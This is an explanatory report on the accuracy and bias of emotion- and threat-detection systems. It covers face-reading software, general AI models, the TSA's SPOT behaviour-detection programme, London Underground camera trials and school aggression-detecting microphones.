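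Face-reading software scores every frame of a video, and somebody has to decide how to combine the scores. In *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026) chose the emotion that scored highest in the most frames. In *MathBuddy*, Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025) built an AI mathematics tutor that uses a webcam and a free face-reading package. The tutor adds up how long each emotion lasted, halving the weight of an episode for every two minutes since it ended. If the result is positive, the tutor challenges the student. Otherwise, it tries to motivate them.

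How software handles missing faces and conflicting readings can matter as much as the classifier. MathBuddy, a tutoring system, records "neutral" when the webcam finds no face, while FaceReader outputs an emotion whether or not it has found one, according to Salas-Cáceres and colleagues. MathBuddy also lets any positive or negative reading override a neutral one, on the grounds that a hint of emotion means the student isn't neutral. This does little harm in a tutor, where a mistake means some unnecessary encouragement, but the same rule in a security system would raise more false alarms.

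### Who labelled the pictures

Much of the software's training on anger comes from photographs labelled by strangers. AffectNet, one of the most popular training collections, has around 300,000 hand-labelled images that researchers found by searching the internet for emotion-related words. RAF-DB is a similar collection of about 30,000. The annotators chose from a short list of labels, often judging from a single still picture, and nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt.

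Merging datasets makes the labels even less precise. To make their 24 datasets comparable, Gaya-Morey and colleagues counted faces labelled "annoyed" and "grumpy" as anger. A classifier trained on such data may be correct according to its training labels when it classifies both a grumpy person and someone about to throw a punch as angry.

People who collect pictures from the internet often describe them as "in the wild", meaning that they show natural behaviour. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, judged 46.5% of 381 images from AffectNet and 35.3% of 380 from RAF-DB to be posed. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks did not rise with the lips. For other expressions they looked for signs such as a recognisable actor, a plain studio background, or a person staring into the camera under artificial light.

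These percentages are rough because Khan and Stinson were guessing from appearances. They also sampled equal numbers of each emotion, so the figures do not directly describe the full collections, in which happy faces are far more common. Still, many posed pictures have clearly got into data that developers treat as natural, and posed faces match the expected patterns much more reliably than spontaneous ones do.

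### Scores on photographs, actors and film clips

Dupré and colleagues ran the broadest independent comparison of commercial products, which is now six years old. They gave eight programs 937 short videos, of which 467 showed people posing one of the six emotions and 470 showed students reacting to film and television scenes. Fourteen volunteers labelled the same videos. The volunteers chose the expected label 72% of the time. The programs did so 54% of the time on average, ranging from 48% to 62%. FaceReader scored 57%, Microsoft's service 53% and Affectiva's 50%. The two best programs came close to the volunteers on posed faces, but most programs did worse on spontaneous ones.

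All eight programs scored well above the 17% expected from guessing among six emotions. But the labels used to score the spontaneous videos were only the opinions of the researchers who built the collection. Of the 470 spontaneous videos, 196 showed happiness, 13 showed fear and only three showed anger. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about spontaneous fear or anger, the emotions a security operator would care about most.

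In August 2026 Salas-Cáceres and colleagues published a test of FaceReader 10, five neural networks and five vision-language models. They used two sets of photographs of actors at the height of a posed expression and two sets of videos of actors speaking. Noldus, which makes FaceReader, claims 98.7% and 97.2% accuracy on the photographs, and the researchers measured 98.7% and 96.2%. FaceReader scored 37% on the first video set and 15% on the second, CREMA-D, where its combined score for anger was below 1 out of 100.

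The researchers describe 15% as worse than guessing, since the CREMA-D clips show six categories. But FaceReader could also answer "surprise", which none of the clips show, and guessing among seven answers would give about 14%, so it did about as well as chance. The result is bad enough to suggest a fault in the test, which may have arisen when the researchers joined the clips into one long file for FaceReader. They showed that missed faces were an unlikely cause, since even a simple detector found a face in all but about 0.2% of the frames. Other tests also suggest that accuracy falls steeply outside the studio. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues cite one in which an earlier version of FaceReader scored 97% on standardised photographs and 31% on stills from films.

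The other systems were also less accurate on video. Average accuracy across all eleven was about 74% on each set of photographs, 45% on the first video collection and 36% on CREMA-D. A neural network trained on AffectNet did best on both video collections, with 61% and 49%. Happiness was consistently the easiest emotion to detect, while anger and fear were among the hardest. Even these results came from actors trying to show an emotion clearly, in good light and facing the camera.

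A classifier can also fail because it has learned one collection's habits. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three leading research models on AffectNet, RAF-DB and a third internet collection called ExpW, then tested each version on all three. Their best model, POSTER++, had these accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
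|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

The 92% is misleading on its own, because the same model gets about half the pictures in the other two collections wrong. Another model fell from 76% on RAF-DB to 37% on ExpW. Jamróz and colleagues write that performance always drops on unfamiliar data, but their figures include exceptions. When trained on either of the other two collections, POSTER++ did better on RAF-DB than on the collection it was trained on, probably because RAF-DB's pictures are easier. An accuracy figure therefore depends heavily on which pictures the tester chose.

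Accuracy also hides failures on rare emotions, because happy and neutral faces make up most of these collections. Jamróz and colleagues therefore report the F1 score as well, which combines precision (P) and sensitivity (S):

F1 = 2PS / (P + S)

POSTER++ was 73% accurate on ExpW, but its F1 score, calculated for each emotion and then averaged, was 0.50. The models did worst on the less common emotions, such as fear, sadness and disgust.

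### Asking the people what they felt

The tests above used an observer's label or an actor's instructions as the ground truth. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, used the participants' own reports. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a small humanoid robot, which tried to evoke a chosen emotion without naming it. After each conversation, the participants said what they had felt. A neural network labelled their facial expressions, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 analysed their words.

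The face module matched the participants' reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Going by the counts in the paper, that is 5 correct answers out of 21, and random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The figure excludes 19 occasions when someone reported a state that the module could not name, such as calmness or attention. The module still produced a label on those occasions, so it was right on 5 of all 40.

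Most of the software's errors made people seem hostile. It labelled people disgusted 14 times and angry 11 times, although the participants mostly reported happiness, calmness or attention. It labelled people disgusted in five of the eight cases where they reported attention. Dragut and colleagues attribute this to a "poker face", meaning that people concentrating on a conversation with a machine furrow their brows and keep still.

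This was a small study of a research network chosen partly for its simplicity, so it can't show how FaceReader would have done. The participants also gave only one report for a whole conversation, during which their feelings may have changed. But GPT-4 was compared with the same reports and did better than the face module, matching 45% of them while choosing among more emotions. It matched 12 of the 14 reports of happiness but was poor at recognizing calmness and attention. It also sometimes mistook the emotion in a story for the emotion of the person telling it, so it could label someone as afraid who recalled being scared but now found it funny.

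### Smiling faces labelled as negative

Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ scored Black players as angrier even when she controlled for how much they were smiling. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as the smiles widened. Rhue reports in *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test* (The Conversation) that Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as white faces on average, and that Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous.

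If an operator uses one threshold for everybody, a group that gets higher anger scores for the same expression will set off more false alarms, though average scores alone don't give the alarm rate. Rhue notes that some companies were developing software to scan crowds for threats and named anger and doubt as the emotions to look for.

The closest thing to a replication is the second half of Khan and Stinson's audit, which used different software and a much wider range of faces. They ran two models, one trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB, on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs that annotators had labelled by apparent race. Among the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23.4% of the white ones were smiling, compared with 33% of the Black, 35.2% of the Indian, 35.6% of the East Asian and 37.7% of the Southeast Asian ones. The differences for Latino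 and Middle Eastern faces were not statistically significant.

The gap was larger for faces with no expression. These made up 32.7% of the negative labels for white people, 51.2% for Black people and 53.9% for Indian people, and all six other groups differed significantly from white people. This is a particular concern for cameras in public places, where many people have no expression.

The audit's percentages are shares of the negative labels, so they would also rise if more of the Black people in FairFace were smiling in their photographs. Rhue's study is stronger in this respect because it accounted for smiling directly, though only among basketball players. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that the problem extends beyond one product, although neither tested the versions that companies sell in 2026.

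Khan and Stinson suspect that the training data are partly to blame, since only 4% of the images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones. They also cite research in which people judged the expressions of people of other races more negatively and saw Black children as angry more readily than white children. If annotators have the same tendencies, adding more photographs of Black people would not solve the problem, because the software would learn the annotators' errors.

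### Microsoft's withdrawal and what is still on sale

Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference to new customers of its Face API on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. The company explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its work with internal and outside researchers had raised questions about privacy and the lack of an agreed definition of emotion. It also concluded that the link between facial expressions and emotional states did not generalise across uses, regions and groups of people. It added that customers could misuse the feature to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft withdrew its estimates of age, gender and smiling at the same time.

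Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* notes that Microsoft ended only open-ended access to these face-reading capabilities through its programming interface. The company said it would keep using them in controlled accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

Other companies did not follow. In 2026 Salas-Cáceres and colleagues still describe FaceReader, Affectiva's AFFDEX 2.0 and Eyeris's EmoVU as products that buyers can use without any training of their own. Developers can also download free packages such as the one in Kar and colleagues' tutor. EU law restricts the use of such software in workplaces and schools, but it is about as easy to get elsewhere as before. Anyone can instead ask a general AI model what the person in a picture is feeling.

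### Newer models, more signals and smaller claims

When results are poor, researchers in this field usually say that they expect newer models to do better, suggest that the software analyze voice, posture and surroundings as well as the face, or say that it was only meant to describe the facial expression.

The first reply is partly right. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) tested general multimodal models, which accept images and sound as well as text, on a range of emotion tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored higher than the older GPT-4o on all eight measures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 38 and 76 out of 100, depending on the task.

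Newer models have also had trouble with harder material. Jia, Xue and colleagues (*Face Is Not All You Need*, 2026) tested seven general models on 2,000 video segments, mostly from existing collections labelled by observers. Many segments had a degraded face, missing sound or no picture. With seven equally common categories, random guessing would score about 14%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash had the highest F1 score, 46.6 out of 100, and the two smallest OpenAI models scored about 26 and 27. The OpenAI and Google models were small and cheap, so the companies' strongest models would probably do better.

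Results from the same benchmark are mixed on whether adding more signals helps. When the details of the face were missing, removing the sound as well cut Gemini's score from 50 to 37 and one Qwen model's from 47 to 31, so the voice clearly helped. But OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was right about 27% of the time with full video and sound, and 50% with sound alone. A weaker model may do worse when it has more signals to combine, though this comparison is loose because the conditions seem to have used different clips. Jia and colleagues also found that all seven models were better at describing faces, bodies and scenes than at inferring an emotion from them.

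*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* reports that every general model tested was more accurate on positive emotions than on negative ones, a bias that people did not show. The best model nearly matched people at judging gestures overall, and two models matched them on tone of voice. A system with this bias would tend to miss distress, whereas the face module in the robot study misread calm people as hostile. An operator would need to find out which way a particular system errs before relying on it.

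Concealed emotion is another difficulty. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that, in Chinese, GPT-5 scored 67 out of 100 on emotions people showed openly and 58 on emotions they hid, while Anthropic's Claude scored 67 and 48. In English, no model scored above 38.33 on hidden emotions. In one scenario, a junior employee answers vague criticism with a pointed question. Most models took the employee to be hurt, but the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. Someone hiding hostility from a guard would be harder to spot than the people in most of these tests.

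General models may also judge facial features unrelated to emotion. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports seven experiments in which GPT-4o chose between faces on traits such as trustworthiness. It picked the face that people's stereotypes would predict about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On competence it did so 88% of the time, compared with about 63% for people. It also attributed criminality to people based on irrelevant facial features. If a security company asked such a model whether a passer-by looked dangerous, the answer might depend on the shape of his face.

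The third reply concedes the most. Georgiou and colleagues separate recognising the expression on a face from inferring the state behind it, such as felt emotion, pain or depression, which they say usually requires other signals and context. This sensible distinction answers the complaint that faces do not reveal feelings, but it does not excuse the poor accuracy figures, because Jamróz and colleagues tested this narrower task and the models still failed on unfamiliar pictures. Software that only recognises expressions is also much less useful to buyers, because a guard could see for himself that a man's face displays anger. Khan and Stinson think the technology suits communication much better than security, since people use their faces to show others things on purpose.

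### No test of danger or distress

None of these tests used threat or distress as the outcome. The testers checked labels against actors' instructions, observers' opinions or, in the robot study, participants' own reports. Nobody recorded whether people who scored high on anger later hit someone, or whether those who scored high on fear needed help. The closest available evidence is how well the systems detect anger and fear.

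On Jia and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Flash caught 56% of the angry clips, with an F1 score of 0.52. By the formula above, its precision was about 48%. Since about one clip in seven was angry, it must have wrongly labelled about 10% of the other clips as angry. At those rates, in the station from the previous section, where 20 of 1,000 people are angry, it would flag roughly 11 of them and 98 people who are not angry, so about one alarm in ten would be correct. That is about as accurate as relying on a scowl, and about as poor at predicting who will attack.

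## Airport officers and station cameras looking for hostile behaviour

Between 2007 and 2012, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, spent about $900 million on a programme in which trained officers, rather than software, tried to pick out dangerous people by their behaviour. By 2012 the programme, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. Unlike the testers of face-reading software, TSA kept records of what happened to the people its officers picked out.

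Most public knowledge of SPOT comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and especially from its 2013 report *Aviation Security*.

### From points to police

Two officers watched the queue at a checkpoint and chatted briefly with some of the passengers. TSA thought they needed less than 30 seconds to observe the average passenger. It had trained them to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like, and each sign on their scoring sheet carried points. Officers were supposed to count only behaviour that stood out from what was normal at that checkpoint.

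If a passenger's points reached a threshold, the officers took the passenger and any companions aside. They patted the passenger down, searched the bags, checked the travel documents and made casual conversation while looking for further signs. This took 13 minutes on average. If the points reached a higher threshold, or the officers found something like a forged passport, they called the police, who could question, release, detain or arrest the passenger.

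GAO counted the results at 49 airports over fiscal years 2011 and 2012:

| Stage | Passengers | Share of those taken aside |
|---|---|---|
| Taken aside for a search and conversation | about 61,000 | 100% |
| Referred to police | about 8,700 | 14% |
| Arrested | 365 | 0.6% |

Officers at these airports made about three quarters of all SPOT referrals. If referrals elsewhere led to arrests at the same rate, TSA spent roughly $800,000 per arrest.

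Arrests are also a poor measure of threats to aircraft. The reasons for arrest that officers could enter in the database were forged documents, illegal immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". Skift, a travel news site, reported GAO's finding that SPOT led to 1,083 arrests in its first four and a half years, none of them on terrorism charges. TSA officials said in 2013 that air marshals had passed 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA rarely if ever learned the results.

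About 1.3 billion passengers went through the checkpoints at SPOT airports in those two years, and nobody knows how many of them TSA officers should have stopped. The records therefore allow a rough estimate of precision for ordinary offences, but sensitivity can't be estimated from them at all.

### Whether officers saw the same signs

Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret some of the signs differently. The referral figures suggest they did, since individual officers made between 0 and 26 referrals per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers had no part in any referral in two years.

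The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO tested. TSA pointed out that airports differ in their passengers and airlines, so some of the variation could be legitimate. But TSA had never measured whether two officers watching the same passenger would record the same signs, so a high score might reflect the officer as much as the traveller.

Five of the 25 officers also said that colleagues at their airports were picking people by race, national origin or appearance, and seven others contacted the auditors to report the same thing. An earlier TSA inquiry at Newark airport found that some profiling took place there, and TSA fired a manager. At Boston, government investigators found no sign that officers had profiled people by race to meet quotas, but they found evidence of "appearance profiling". The referral database had no field for race, so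 nobody could check the claims against the full record.

### What research has found about spotting liars

GAO reviewed four meta-analyses that together pooled more than 400 studies from 60 years of research on detecting deception. On average, people judging from behaviour correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If someone is right 54% of the time about both liars and honest people, their judgement that a person is lying multiplies the odds of a lie by about 1.2 (54 divided by 46). The invented station detector multiplied the odds by 18.

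Training does not seem to help much in detecting lies. A 2006 meta-analysis found no difference between people trained in fields such as law enforcement and people without training. Fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact, the signs researchers have studied most, correlate only weakly with lying. In experiments, liars tend to move their hands and feet less, although many people believe they move them more.

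A small 2010 study tested a similar programme at an airport in another country. Passengers whom officers picked for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with passengers who matched them in physical appearance. They concluded that the original difference was "more the result of profiling" than of watching behaviour.

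Most of this research concerns lies about past events, and much less concerns whether behaviour reveals what someone plans to do. In a 2008 study for the Defense Department, the JASON advisory group found no scientific evidence that future behaviour or intent can be inferred from physical signs of fear or nervousness. It also criticised treating the discovery of drug smugglers or people with warrants as proof that a method can find terrorists.

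The findings were slightly more encouraging for methods that SPOT did not use, such as asking unexpected questions in an interview or checking video frame by frame for expressions that last milliseconds. Frame-by-frame checking takes hours, so officers could not use it at a checkpoint.

### TSA's defence

In 2013, GAO recommended limiting funding for behaviour detection until TSA had scientific evidence that it worked. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, rejected the recommendation, arguing that the research on lying did not reflect conditions in airports and that the auditors had left out unpublished studies and research on verbal signs. According to The Fiscal Times, TSA also pointed to similar methods in dozens of other countries, including the United Kingdom and Israel.

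The auditors answered that their evidence included high-stakes cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer, and that they had reviewed the unpublished studies the department gave them. They also noted that the official conversation with a passenger began only after officers had chosen that passenger. Other countries' use of these methods is weak evidence that they work unless one of those countries has measured the results.

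The department also said that SPOT was not trying to catch liars or terrorists, only to notice simple emotions such as fear and stress and send people who showed them for a closer search. This is hard to reconcile with TSA's strategic plan, under which the work "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm". But this defence contains a better argument than the others. A bomb on an aircraft would do so much more harm than a 13-minute search that searching could be worthwhile even when the chance of a threat is tiny.

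That argument justifies searching some passengers, but not choosing the ones who look nervous. Many people in airport queues are nervous because they are late, afraid of flying or travelling with a toddler. If fear and stress do not distinguish attackers from these passengers, TSA could have searched the same number of people at random, with the same chance of finding an attacker and no room for profiling. So the case for SPOT depends on whether its officers did better than random selection.

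### The validation study

A study commissioned by the department and published in April 2011 compared the SPOT procedure with random selection. Over 11 months at 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers picked by SPOT and 71,589 picked at random. The study counted passengers as high-risk if they had forged documents, carried illegal or seriously prohibited items, or were arrested. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on which of these outcomes the study used.

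GAO found that the two groups had not gone through the same process. Passengers picked by SPOT already had enough points to trigger a search, while passengers picked at random usually had few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police. If a search took 5 points and a police call took 8, a passenger picked by SPOT would need 3 more points for a police call, while one picked at random might need all 8. Since nobody gets arrested without meeting a police officer, this inflated the arrest figures for SPOT.

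Every arrest in the random group involved forged documents or a seriously prohibited or illegal item. Police arrested most of the SPOT group for other reasons, such as outstanding warrants, disorderly conduct or public drunkenness, which officers can notice without inferring emotion.

Other flaws also make the comparison hard to trust:

- The officers doing the searches knew how each passenger had been selected, so they may have searched the random group less thoroughly.
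- TSA collected 61% of the random sample between July and September 2010, but only 33% of the SPOT sample, although the mix of travellers changes with the season.
- Airports joined by choice, and some excluded certain types of passenger whom local officials thought it unreasonable to search.
- At one airport, officers called out numbers that seemed random to them, such as "seven", and then picked the seventh passenger.

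The second half of the study looked at 247,630 earlier SPOT referrals and found that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were associated with at least one of the high-risk outcomes. GAO repeated the analysis on all the data together and found 18 such signs. It also found that, on at least one measure, 20 signs were more common among passengers who turned out not to be high-risk. The original study had not reported this.

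Neither count is very informative. The auditors thought the database was too unreliable for this kind of analysis, partly because officers could enter only eight behaviours per passenger. The data also covered only people who had already reached the threshold for a search. A sign could look harmless in that group just because the people without it had reached the threshold by showing more suspicious signs.

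The department told the auditors that a panel of 12 outside experts had agreed that SPOT did much better than random selection. The panel had met for one day, and its members had not seen the list of signs, the data or the full final report. Several said this hampered their work.

The study addressed the right question but did not answer it. Even after correcting for the study's flaws, officers who watch queues every day may well find more people with warrants or forged papers than random selection would. But the study included no attackers, and it could not show that the signs of fear on SPOT's list were linked to planning an attack.

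### The 2017 review and the end of SPOT

Congress responded in 2015 by withholding $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported its evidence. TSA cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and hired a contractor to search for supporting literature. The new list included the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reviewed all 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list. Of these, 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, or screenshots of medical websites, and another 21 discussed research without presenting any of their own. Of the 20 original studies, 5 fell below accepted research standards and 12 did not concern the signs that TSA had cited them for. The remaining three supported 8 of the 36 signs, so TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28. Those signs may still be useful, but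 after more than a decade TSA should have been able to produce better evidence if it had any.

TSA closed the stand-alone programme in 2017 and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer. It moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million into ordinary checkpoint screening, according to GAO, and officials there said the 2013 recommendation was one of several reasons for the cuts. The Fiscal Times attributed the earlier reductions mostly to saving money.

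GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that trained screeners still used behaviour detection after the programme ended, largely alongside dog teams, and TSA added a check for unlawful profiling later that year. Air marshals also watched selected passengers in flight under a separate programme, Quiet Skies. They recorded, for example, whether a passenger seemed "abnormally aware" of her surroundings, according to US senator Rand Paul, who says the programme never stopped a terrorist attack. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* reports that Homeland Security secretary Kristi Noem ended it in June 2025.

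### Cameras at Willesden Green

From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tested software meant to detect trouble at Willesden Green station in north-west London. TfL's *Smart Stations*, a partly blacked-out report that is now public, describes how the software analysed images from the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old and had no microphones. The software sent alerts to a screen in the supervisors' office and to their iPads.

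TfL considered 77 possible uses for the software and chose 11 groups of them. The software would look for people on the track, people lying on the floor, weapons, wheelchairs, litter, abandoned bags, fare dodgers and much else. It generated more than 44,000 alerts. The figures below cover some of those alerts, including occasions when staff acted out an incident to train or test the software.

| What the software detected | Alerts |
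|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Someone entering a closed platform or passing the platform-end gates | just over 7,000 |
| Someone beyond the yellow line for over 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Someone on a bench for over 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | 644 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Someone leaning over the platform edge | 39 |
| Weapons | 6 |

TfL had also wanted to detect aggression but gave this up. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* points out that TfL gave a lack of training data as one reason and blacked out the others. TfL's training method suggests why the data were a problem. Staff spent many days acting out the incidents they wanted the software to recognise. One of them fell over on the stairs, and a police firearms officer walked around the closed station with a machete and a handgun. Acting works for a fall,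 because one person lying on a floor looks much like another. It is harder to act out the full range of real aggression, since a man can threaten someone by standing very close and speaking quietly.

TfL used raised arms instead, because they are common in acts of aggression. By the standards that psychologists apply to faces, this is a weak sign, since much aggression involves no raised arms and people also raise their arms to wave, stretch or put on a coat. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* mentions false alarms of this kind. TfL recorded no workplace violence at the station during the trial, so the 66 alerts are almost no evidence of whether the software would have caught an attack on staff. No real weapon appeared during the trial either.

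TfL also suggested a use for raised arms that makes more sense. A member of staff who felt threatened and could not reach a radio could raise their arms to alert the supervisor. The software doesn't have to infer how the person feels, because they make the gesture on purpose, to a camera they know is there, and it has an agreed meaning.

### Errors and ignored alerts

Some alerts were wrong because the software could not tell a child's scooter from an e-scooter, or an unfolded folding bicycle from an ordinary one. TfL eventually switched both detectors off. Sunlight and shadows also caused errors.

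Perhaps more often, the software correctly detected things that nobody needed to know about. It accurately found newspapers and paper cups, which annoyed staff until TfL disabled the litter alert. It reported train drivers who walked through a platform gate after emptying a train. It also flagged parents and children going through the ticket gates together as fare dodgers, until TfL set it to ignore people shorter than the gate.

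Supervisors could mark an alert as invalid, valid with action required, or valid with no action required. TfL does not give totals for these answers, which would have shown how many alerts were useful. Staff acknowledged 63% of the alerts for crime and antisocial behaviour, nearly all of which concerned bicycles and scooters, but only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which were meant to help prevent suicides. Staff may have acted on some alerts without touching the screen, and TfL noticed many more announcements asking people to step back from the yellow line. But use of the system was voluntary and fell in the later months. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts days late, so TfL set the system to close any alert left unanswered for an hour.

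The response to fare evasion changed most during the trial. TfL at first blurred every face and had agreed with the unions not to send fare alerts to station staff, because confronting fare dodgers might lead to violence. It later removed the blurring for people caught evading fares, so that inspectors could identify repeat offenders. Staff filed too few reports to build a case against anyone.

### Emotion estimates at Network Rail stations

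Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway infrastructure, had tested similar cameras at Waterloo, Dawlish and Marsden, and the results encouraged TfL to run its own trial. In June 2024 WIRED reported, from documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that Network Rail had also put images of passengers through Amazon software that estimated their age, gender and emotions. The documents mentioned possibly using the results for advertising. A wrong guess would do less harm in advertising than in security, but the software would still be inferring emotions from the faces of people who were mostly walking through a station.

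### Detecting an event or inferring an intention

SPOT tried to detect intentions, while most of the alerts at Willesden Green were for events that a camera could see. When the software reports a person on the track, a supervisor can quickly check the picture. TfL can test the detector by having somebody stand on the track after the last train. The trains also have to stop whether the person is drunk, suicidal or fetching a dropped phone. Night-shift supervisors asked TfL to turn off every alert outside operating hours except the one for a person on the track.

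A picture of a nervous traveller can't show whether the person intends to attack an aircraft. Testers can't easily stage that intent, because an actor pretending to be an attacker shows what people think attackers look like. The right response depends on why the traveller is nervous, which the officer doesn't know. Even SPOT relied partly on what officers found. They called the police if they found a forged document, however few points the passenger had, and GAO suggested that a fairer study would have sent passengers in both groups to the police only when officers found a serious prohibited or illegal item.

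Detecting events gives a late warning, because a person on the track is already in danger. A system that recognised despair on the platform could bring help sooner. TfL's safeguarding alerts were an attempt to warn staff earlier. Its specialists chose triggers such as ten minutes on a bench, or half a minute beyond the yellow line, based partly on what people had done before previous suicide attempts on the network. The software measured only position and time, but the alerts relied on a guess about the person's state of mind.

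That guess must usually have been wrong, since most people who sit on a bench for ten minutes are waiting for someone or resting. These errors were tolerable because the response was only a friendly check, in which a supervisor looked at the picture, made an announcement or sent somebody to talk to the person.

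## Microphones that listen for aggression

TfL gave up on detecting aggression with the cameras at Willesden Green. Sound Intelligence, a Dutch company, makes software designed to detect aggression from people's voices. Louroe Electronics, a Californian manufacturer, began loading the software onto its microphones in 2015. Louroe's customers include schools, hospitals and prisons, and the company promised in its marketing that security officers could resolve a conflict "before it turns into physical violence".

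ProPublica's *The Unproven, Invasive Surveillance Technology Schools Are Using to Monitor Students* (2019) describes probably the fullest public test of the device, in which reporters tried it on the voices of 40 high-school students.

### From a voice to an alert

*Methodology*, a companion article by Kao and Gillum, describes how the device works. Dozens of times a second, the software converts the sound into acoustic features, which are numbers that summarise its mix of frequencies. A classifier then gives each slice of sound a score from 0 to 1. Sound Intelligence trained the classifier on recordings it had labelled aggressive or not aggressive, so a high score means that the sound resembles the recordings labelled aggressive. If the score stays above a threshold for long enough, the device alerts security staff by text message or through their surveillance system, and the alert identifies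 the microphone.

The device does not use loudness as a feature, because loudness depends on how far away the speaker is. But customers set its general sensitivity, the minimum duration, and how far a sound must rise above the background noise before the device reacts.

The detector does not use the words spoken. An old clip of Gilbert Gottfried, a comedian with a rasping voice, set it off. Quiet anger without strain in the voice did not, so the device would probably miss a threat made in a low voice. Psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour directed at another person with the immediate intent to cause harm, and the acoustic features measure neither the intent nor the target. The device's web page displays the more modest message "StressedVoice detected".

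### Forty students and one detector

Kao and Gillum bought a Louroe microphone, licensed the software and rewired the device so they could replay recordings directly into it. They then mounted microphones on the ceilings of an arts school in Queens, New York, and a high school in Westport, Connecticut, and recorded more than three hours of sound from students aged 15 to 18.

For about two of those hours, groups of students played games such as Pictionary. Nobody was aggressive or pretended to be, yet the detector went off 565 times, or more than four times a minute. Screams and shouts set it off 402 times, loud discussion 75 times, laughter 43 times and cheering 42 times. The cheering when pizza arrived for lunch triggered it. A school would have received fewer messages, because the device sends only one when several alarms come close together. Kao and Gillum also say the rate is not representative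 of ordinary use.

The reporters then recorded students in pairs. The students sang, tried to scream aggressively, and acted out comic strips about fear, frustration and anger. Some of the screams were unconvincing, so two listeners judged whether a reasonable school administrator would be concerned and investigate on hearing each one, and a third listener settled disagreements.

| Sound from the student pairs | Set off the detector | Did not | Share that set it off |
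|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive screams and shouts | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| Coughs | 4 | 7 | 36% |
| Other screams and shouts | 17 | 33 | 34% |
| Laughter | 16 | 38 | 30% |
| Singing | 3 | 13 | 19% |

The detector responded to 46% of the aggressive screams and 34% of the others, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a scream is aggressive by only about 1.4. If one scream in 20 at a school is aggressive, an alarm raises the probability from 5% to about 7%. The reporters recorded so few screams that even this small difference could be luck.

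The detector did better with ordinary conversation, most of which did not set it off. So it does detect something, but mostly a raised or strained voice, which anyone in the room would notice.

The aggressive screams were performances, and real ones may sound different. This objection applies less to the false alarms, because most of them came from students who were not acting. On Sound Intelligence's advice, the reporters set the detector to ignore any sound less than 10 decibels above the background. The original recommendation was 5 decibels, which would probably have produced more false alarms and fewer misses.

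Ordinary speech set off the detector 27 times in the paired recordings, and all of the speakers were girls. Two girls regularly triggered it by laughing, singing or speaking. Kao and Gillum compared 2,000 high-scoring slices of sound with 2,000 low-scoring ones and found that the high-scoring slices tended to be higher in pitch, with more energy at high frequencies and a rougher, noisier tone. Girls' normal voices are closer to that pattern than boys' voices, so a single threshold for the whole school will produce more false alarms about girls.

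### What changing the threshold can do

Customers who get too many false alarms can raise the threshold. Suppose a cough scores 0.8, a threatening shout 0.7 and a terrified shriek 0. With a threshold of 0.75, the device goes off at the cough but misses the shout. Any threshold low enough to catch the shout also catches the cough, and the device can catch the shriek only if it goes off at every sound.

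Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity, because it can't change how the classifier ranks sounds. Training fixed that ranking before the customer received the detector. These scores are invented, but the problem with shrieks is real, as one of the shrillest screams in the test scored zero for most of its length.

A longer minimum duration would filter out some coughs and keep long shouts, but it would also filter out short shouts and keep long cheers.

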